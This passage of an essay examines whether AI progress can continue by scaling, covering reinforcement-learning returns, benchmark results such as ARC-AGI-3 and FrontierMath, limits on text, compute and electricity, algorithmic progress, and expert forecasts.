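If all 16 attempts fail, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.002%. The method therefore needs a model that already solves a problem occasionally. *CoScale-RL* (2026) addresses this by training the model on worked solutions to a problem until it sometimes succeeds, and only then starting reinforcement learning.

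Longer reasoning helps because a network does a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing down intermediate results gives the model more computation and lets it return to those results later. Training teaches it to use the extra length well. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to reason, with the earlier model it was probably based on. The reasoning model did somewhat better with the same number of tokens. It could also use about 30 times as many tokens productively, which contributed much more to its higher score.

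### Ord's ten-thousandfold estimate

Ord argues that both methods give only logarithmic returns and that the returns from reinforcement learning are much poorer. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. They plot accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer, its accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second slope is half as steep, Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

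The exact figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through 33% and 66% gives about 4,000. An S-curve gives about 11,000, and Ord thinks the graph shows the middle of one. A later OpenAI graph supports his rule of thumb. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increases 10,000-fold, from early in o1's training to the end of o3's.

One reason for the poor returns is that the model learns little from each answer. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

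He compares this with the jumps between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more compute per answer. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as compute per answer for the same gain, so an equivalent jump would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

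Such increases were affordable at first because developers started with very little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute, the total cost of training rises by only about 9%. But once the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for its model Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected one or two more cheap jumps after GPT-5. He thought developers would then depend mainly on longer reasoning, which they have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

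Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer answers but disputes both the cost and the size of the estimate. The price of a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After adjusting for the different price per token, the same result cost about a third as much. Epoch AI cautions that the trend may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

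It also notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of reasoning time. For those tasks, there is no exchange rate between training compute and reasoning compute.

### What newer studies found

Ord had to read his slopes off a few published graphs. Khatri and colleagues instead ran experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time, and fitted the results with an S-curve:

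*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*₀/*C*)^*B*).

*R* is the share of problems solved after training with compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. At *C*₀ the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve. The middle of the curve is close to a log-linear trend. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run correctly predicted the result after 100,000.

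The formula also shows that Ord's estimate depends heavily on *B*, the steepness of the curve. Going from a fifth to four-fifths of the total gain takes 16^(1/*B*) times the compute. That is about 10,000 times if *B* is 0.3 but about 100 times if *B* is 0.6, because doubling *B* reduces the multiple to its square root. Epoch AI notes that the best recipe in this study had a curve more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used method. The runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so we can't just replace Ord's figure with 100. But his estimate describes the methods of 2024 and early 2025, and a moderate improvement in method would greatly reduce it.

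The ceilings are more worrying for anyone who hopes to succeed by adding compute alone. Even the best recipe would level off at 61% of the held-out problems on the smaller of the two models tested. However, a ceiling can have a mundane cause such as rounding, which made the programs that generated answers calculate slightly different probabilities from the programs that updated the model. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the network's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. The larger model also had a higher ceiling.

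More pretraining makes the curve steeper as well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The share of puzzles solved rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and the gain was larger for models pretrained on more games. Lower pretraining loss also predicted better results after the same amount of reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. A slope measured on o1 may therefore be too low for a later model with better pretraining.

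In ordinary games, too, how large the returns look depends on how performance is measured. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports training networks to play two video games and comparing them by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. For every tenfold increase in compute, the rating rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a network trained with ten times the compute therefore gets the higher score in nearly 80% of head-to-head comparisons. Although the rating grows only logarithmically with compute, most players would call a gain of that size large. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every game follows such a regular law, because in one of the two games the best network size did not increase steadily with compute.

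These studies support "scaling alone" in the wider sense, in which developers add compute at any stage of training. With a fixed recipe, ability rises logarithmically with more reinforcement learning, up to some ceiling. The studies don't support the narrow sense, in which developers add only web data and pretraining, except by showing that better pretraining increases the gains from later training.

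### Scores since 2024

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026 scores 161. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. The index does not show how much of this rise came from better models and how much from longer reasoning. For example, the table lists the same score for Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking and with a thinking budget of 120,000 tokens.

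The scores also don't follow training compute closely. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, put Grok 4's training compute at about eight times GPT-5's, but Grok 4 scores three points lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out eight months after GPT-5 and nearly matches its score with about a seventh of the estimated compute. Better methods and data must account for much of the progress.

The length of task that models can complete has also grown quickly. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. This rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

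### More tasks in the training distribution

One can accept these gains and still doubt that the models reason beyond their training data. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel's essay on sample efficiency, describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce data. The developer uses compute and a checker to find correct solutions, then trains the model to predict them much as it learned to predict web text. On this view, a model improves at whatever its developer collects tasks for. Data companies advertise for specialists who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings, which suggests that developers need examples of specific skills.

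Patel also cites an estimate that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks rivals can catch up because a public model's answers give them training data, though the answers don't reveal the developer's training methods. The short gap is weak evidence for this explanation, because methods also spread. For example, a published paper now describes the precision fix that raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

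Shen and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning more directly in chess, by comparing the probability of each move before and after training. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it also moved some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but on others it made a wrong move more likely. The models became much more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt. For the larger models, the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, and more pretraining improved that chance more.

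This partly supports Patel. A move with a probability of 4% has about an even chance of turning up at least once in 16 attempts, so the training often taught the model to make reliably a move it could already find by luck. But gains in reliability compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right more often can in practice solve a problem it could not solve before, even though none of the steps is new to it.

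Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, thinks language models generalise poorly and perform unevenly even in well-funded areas such as programming. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data, because most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. He plans to sell such data, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion. Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the newest models are becoming more specialised. They keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics, where rewards are clear, while their language and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He is only about 40% confident in this.

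OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains some evidence of uneven progress. The table shows scores in per cent for two successive models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| GeneBench Pro (biology) | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4 | 49.3 |
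| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 |

The company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an index, which rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. A missing source of training data would explain the small gains, but so would unclear marking or errors in a test's answers.

Users' votes show a similar pattern. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports late-November rankings based on votes by people who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 comes first for building web pages, but in the general ranking it is level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Hunt would expect this, although people asking everyday questions may not notice that a model has become better at hard ones.

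Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind suggests a more specific limit in the position paper "LLMs can't jump". As The Decoder summarises it, he thinks language models are good at deduction and at generalising from examples, but cannot invent a cause that has no precedent in language. He proposes combining them with world models, programs that predict the effects of actions, so that they can run imaginary experiments.

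The idea that developers have merely brought more tasks into the training distribution is hard to refute unless someone states the limits of that distribution beforehand. Otherwise a sceptic can always say that a solved problem resembled something in the data. A good test would use tasks that the developer has never seen and has not built similar training environments for. It would give every model the same budget, so that a higher score does not just reflect more attempts. Someone outside the company would check the answers.

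### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to this among the well-known benchmarks. The model gets no instructions and has to explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

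ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapter run about $19,000.

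Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the lower score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW had also published. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the standard harness. How a model stores its earlier work can therefore affect its score more than how much it reasons at each step.

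The change of harness does not explain the whole improvement. In July, OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on the same two functions (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). If Sol started at about 7.8%, it reached roughly 23%. Astra scores far higher than Sol with either harness.

Astra also needed little experience of each game. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested. It wrote down how a game worked as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. These results do not settle Zahavy's objection, because the games let a model try things and see what happens, which is close to the remedy he proposes. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training data.

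ARC Prize ran the test itself on games that it does not publish, so the result does well on secrecy and independent checking. The budget is only partly controlled, because ARC Prize reports the costs but running different models in the same harness can still cost very different amounts. The remaining gap is that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of other small games with hidden rules. If it did, Patel could say that such games are now within the training distribution. But that distribution would be very broad, since the model still had to discover the rules of each new game.

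OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining and reinforcement learning. The score therefore supports "scaling alone" only in the loosest sense, which includes better algorithms and data. More reasoning time is unlikely to be the main cause, given the 96.7% figure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains typically level off as models spend longer reasoning.

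### Open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level problems with known but unpublished answers. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of an earlier version of the set. GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% of the corrected version, according to OpenAI's measurement. At that level, the set can hardly distinguish between future models. A high score also doesn't show whether a problem needed a new idea or a skilful combination of known methods.

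Problems that no mathematician has solved are a better test of novelty, because their solutions cannot be in the training data. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. It also published two results about the gaps between prime numbers, produced with GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

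A Lean proof removes most doubt about an argument's validity, although a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs may contain errors. Validity is only one of the four conditions. Nobody outside the company knows how many problems the models tried, how much compute they used on each, or what similar problems they had trained on. Many attempts probably failed, since OpenAI's models worked on open problems for a long time before the first breakthroughs.

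Even so, a single correct proof of an unsolved problem refutes the strongest version of the claim that models can't go beyond their data. Frequent failures make the method less useful and more expensive, but it can still produce something new. A defender of the claim can reply that the proof used familiar techniques, but this is often true of human proofs too, so the defender needs a criterion for what counts as a new technique. As with ARC-AGI-3, the results come from models that had both better methods and more compute. They are evidence that the current approach, broadly understood, can solve new problems, but little evidence of what more web data would have achieved without reinforcement learning.

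### Questions without an answer key

Games and proofs are well suited to reinforcement learning because games have scores and proofs have checkers, but much research has neither. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering work, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

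This study meets two of the conditions well, because the questions were not public and the people best placed to judge the answers judged them. Its agents were also built using every kind of scaling that developers used at the time, including better algorithms, so their failure is evidence against "scaling alone" even in its loosest sense, as of mid-2026. Two papers are a tiny sample, and GPT-6 Astra came out two months later. But the agents failed where Hunt and Ho would expect them to, on work that is hard to write an automatic checker for.

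## Forecasts of inputs and of general AI

If returns are logarithmic, a forecast of AI progress depends on how long developers can keep multiplying their text, chips, electricity and money, and on how far improved algorithms can replace these inputs.

### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the text supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and later updated it with figures for 2024. They used Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines can reach. Assuming about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, and allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens (95% confidence interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion).

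Much of this text is low quality. Earlier filtering experiments suggest that developers can use 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. Training on the good part repeatedly can help as much as having up to five times as much new text. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in ln 40 / ln 2.4, or 4.2 years, which is 2028. The full model of Villalobos and colleagues has the same median, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date is about a year earlier if developers overtrain their models, which means training a smaller network on more text than is optimal so that it is cheaper to run.

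The date when the text runs out depends little on the size of the stock. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, twice as much text would last only nine or ten months longer. The table shows the estimates before any adjustment for quality.

| Source | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages | 130 |
| Indexed web | 510 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 |
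| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

Villalobos and colleagues converted images and video into an equivalent number of text tokens, and concluded that neither stock is large enough to prevent a shortage. Private messages and posts on closed platforms would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but training on them would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write isn't promising either, because ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

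Models can produce almost any amount of text. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on such text works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the result, but the evidence elsewhere is mixed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, still found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the final model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Synthetic data has been more useful in post-training.

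Stanford HAI repeats the 2026 to 2032 forecast and adds that some leading researchers think the good text has already run out. It also cites an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that AI has generated more than half of new online content since January 2025. If so, the amount of human text on the web may grow much more slowly than the web itself.

### A hundred times the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

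1. At fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 / ln 5, or 2.9 years. It takes 3.3 years at fourfold and 2.6 at sixfold.
2. The performance of AI hardware has grown 43% a year, according to Buntz (2025), in *AI's great compression*. If the price of a chip stays the same, a given amount of computation gets 30% cheaper each year. After 2.9 years it costs 36% of the original price.
3. A hundred times the computation at 36% of the price costs 36 times as much. A training run that costs $500 million today would be followed by one that costs $18 billion.

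The assumption about chip prices is the weakest part. New chips often cost more than the ones they replace, which would raise the total cost, though developers can lower it by using less precise arithmetic.

A large technology company could pay $18 billion if it expected a good return. But the next hundredfold increase, another 2.9 years later, would raise the cost of a single run to about $650 billion. That is almost as much as the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together plan for all their capital spending in 2026, which is up 77% on 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). On the Chinchilla curve, each hundredfold increase slightly more than halves the reducible loss. The industry can probably afford one such halving from larger runs alone, but it is hard to see who would pay for the second.

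A training run 100 times as large as Grok 4's would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the amount at which Villalobos and colleagues expect a compute-optimal run to use up the stock of text. If growth continues on trend from Grok 4's release in July 2025, runs will reach that size in mid-2028. If both trends continue, developers will run short of new human text at about the time a single run starts to cost tens of billions of dollars.

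The world's supply of chips does not rule out such a run. Stanford HAI estimates that total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and was growing 3.3-fold a year. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Training Grok 4 would have occupied roughly 150,000 H100s for that long, or less than 1% of the total. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year and total capacity 3.3-fold, that share would roughly triple by 2028 but still be small. However, chips that are training one model cannot also serve customers or run experiments, so companies may prefer to use them for those purposes.

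The supply of chips was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production in 2025, while processor dies were not in short supply.

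Electricity supply may be harder to multiply. AI data centres could draw 13.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 29.6 a year later, which is close to New York State's peak demand. Three more years of growth at that rate would take them to about ten times that peak. Local opposition is also growing. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

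### Better algorithms as a substitute

Estimates of how much compute better methods save each year vary widely.

| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | Scores of small models on ten fairly easy tests, 2019–2025 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.5-fold (1.3 to 6.3) | Performance of language models |
| Figure used by Ord | 3-fold | Training compute for a given result |

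The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. Villalobos and colleagues put it at 0.1 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, with a central value of 0.4. At the central value, better algorithms alone have the same effect every five years as a hundredfold increase in compute. The equivalent increase is threefold at the low end of the range and 10,000-fold at the high end. At Patel and Han's rate, a hundredfold gain takes about seven years.

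The interval is wide partly because a new model usually differs from the previous one in size, data and method at once, so an analyst has to estimate how much each change contributed. Patel and Han's figure may be the lowest because they measured only small runs, although it counts gains from better training text as well as better networks. All three estimates leave out much of what developers have gained since 2024 from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

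Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster than any of these figures, by between 9- and 900-fold a year depending on the level. But that drop also reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between companies, so it doesn't measure the rate of algorithmic progress in training.

Villalobos and colleagues suggest that better algorithms could make up for the shortage of text. Their comparison with the growth in dataset size is a little generous, since the 0.4 orders of magnitude refer to compute. In compute-optimal training, data grows only with the square root of compute, so a method that saves 0.4 orders of magnitude of compute saves only 0.2 orders of magnitude of tokens, or about half the yearly growth in dataset size. Methods aimed at saving data, such as the strong regularisation and ensembles that Kim and colleagues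 tested, could do better.

Progress in algorithms may also slow down once growth in compute does, because of the experiments that Kaplan mentions.

### Why some experts expect scaling to fall short

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the current era of AI with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers", because the scale is already so big. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes him in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The example above supports him in part, because a company can raise the money for one more hundredfold increase far more easily than for two. Sutskever expects the computers to remain useful for testing new ideas.

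Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more basic objection. He thinks scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, because they learn by predicting raw data one token at a time. His alternative, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), predicts a compressed description of what will happen and leaves out unimportant detail. A second system would act, observe the consequences and apply what it learned to new situations. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. That is promising for robots, but it doesn't show that language models will stop improving. Frontier models have since solved open problems in mathematics without JEPA. According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

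Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones through better training. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an article that Claude wrote and that contains errors, gives Llama 3 8B as an example. This 2024 model outscored Falcon 180B, a leading open model from 2023 with 22 times as many parameters. The comparison shows that parameter count is a poor measure of ability. It is much weaker evidence against scaling data, because Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than four times Falcon's total of about 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 8B still used only about a fifth of the compute, by the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

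Hooker also sat on the 12-person panel behind the third report of AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI. In the report, published on 10 November 2026, the panel concluded that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. According to Constantin, the panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

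The headline about scaling "running out of road" is stronger than the panel's conclusion. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and compute at the time of use, which is scaling in the wider sense. The panel also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. It is therefore sceptical about one way of making progress, but does not predict that progress will stop.

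### Why others expect continued gains

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI bases his expectations on the company's loss series and on his view that small reductions in loss will matter more as models approach the irreducible loss. If he is right, a flattening loss curve would not be a reason to expect ability to plateau. No one has published a measurement that tests this view.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 (quoted in Ord's *Broad Timelines*). He expected it to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He therefore accepts that the inputs are enormous, but thinks developers can afford them for long enough. In 2023 he put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI has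 begun to speed up its own development, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If AI systems can do much of the research, algorithms could keep improving quickly after growth in spending slows, although the experiments would still need chips.

All four men have a commercial interest in their positions. Pachocki and Amodei work for companies that sell large models, while Sutskever and LeCun have founded companies that pursue alternatives.

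Ord has argued at length that the returns from scaling are poor, but his median date for transformative AI is still 2038. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of early dates, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Even allowing for the different thresholds, someone can accept the mathematics of diminishing returns and still consider general AI fairly likely within 15 years.

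### What the surveys asked

In a survey of 475 people published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. They answered before the release of GPT-5 and before any of the results of 2026, and "current approaches" meant the approaches of that time. Respondents were asked about a method and not about a date, so someone who expects new ideas to produce AGI in 2030 could be among the 76%.

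Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had presented at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question did not mention scaling. According to Ord, the expected dates moved about 30% closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the 80% interval of the combined forecast still ran from years to centuries.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the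 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra's September results on unfamiliar games and the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. None of the three surveys covers researchers' views at the end of 2026 or includes a question about whether more web data alone would be enough.

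### The plateau predicted in 2024

In 2024, forum readers expected returns to diminish and AI's effects to arrive more slowly. This forecast did badly for general capability, although press reports late that year about disappointing larger models seemed to support it. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's main generations and found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Less time passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the annual growth rate was nearly the same both times, between 3.6- and 3.8-fold. Epoch AI also found large gains from each generation to the next on the tests people cared about at the time, though it chose those tests by judgement.

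Progress has continued since GPT-5. Stanford HAI concluded in 2026 that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. One of its examples, a rise from 60% to nearly 100% in a year on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, is weak evidence because an OpenAI audit found that frontier models had seen some of the test's problems in training. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the Epoch Capabilities Index support the same conclusion.

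The sceptics of 2024 were right that progress from pretraining had slowed. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models hardly moved for almost three years, and GPT-4.5 disappointed despite its size. But the sceptics were wrong to assume that developers had no other way to improve a model. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better-chosen data produced most of the gains of 2024 and 2025.

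For the same reason, these gains don't refute the claim about web data. They came largely from changing the method, whereas the log-linear trend describes what happens when the method stays the same and the number of examples grows. To refute the claim, researchers would have to train the same kind of model on more and more web data of the same mixture and find that each tenfold increase improves accuracy by more than the last. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with up to 100 billion pairs, each tenfold increase improved ImageNet accuracy by less than the last.
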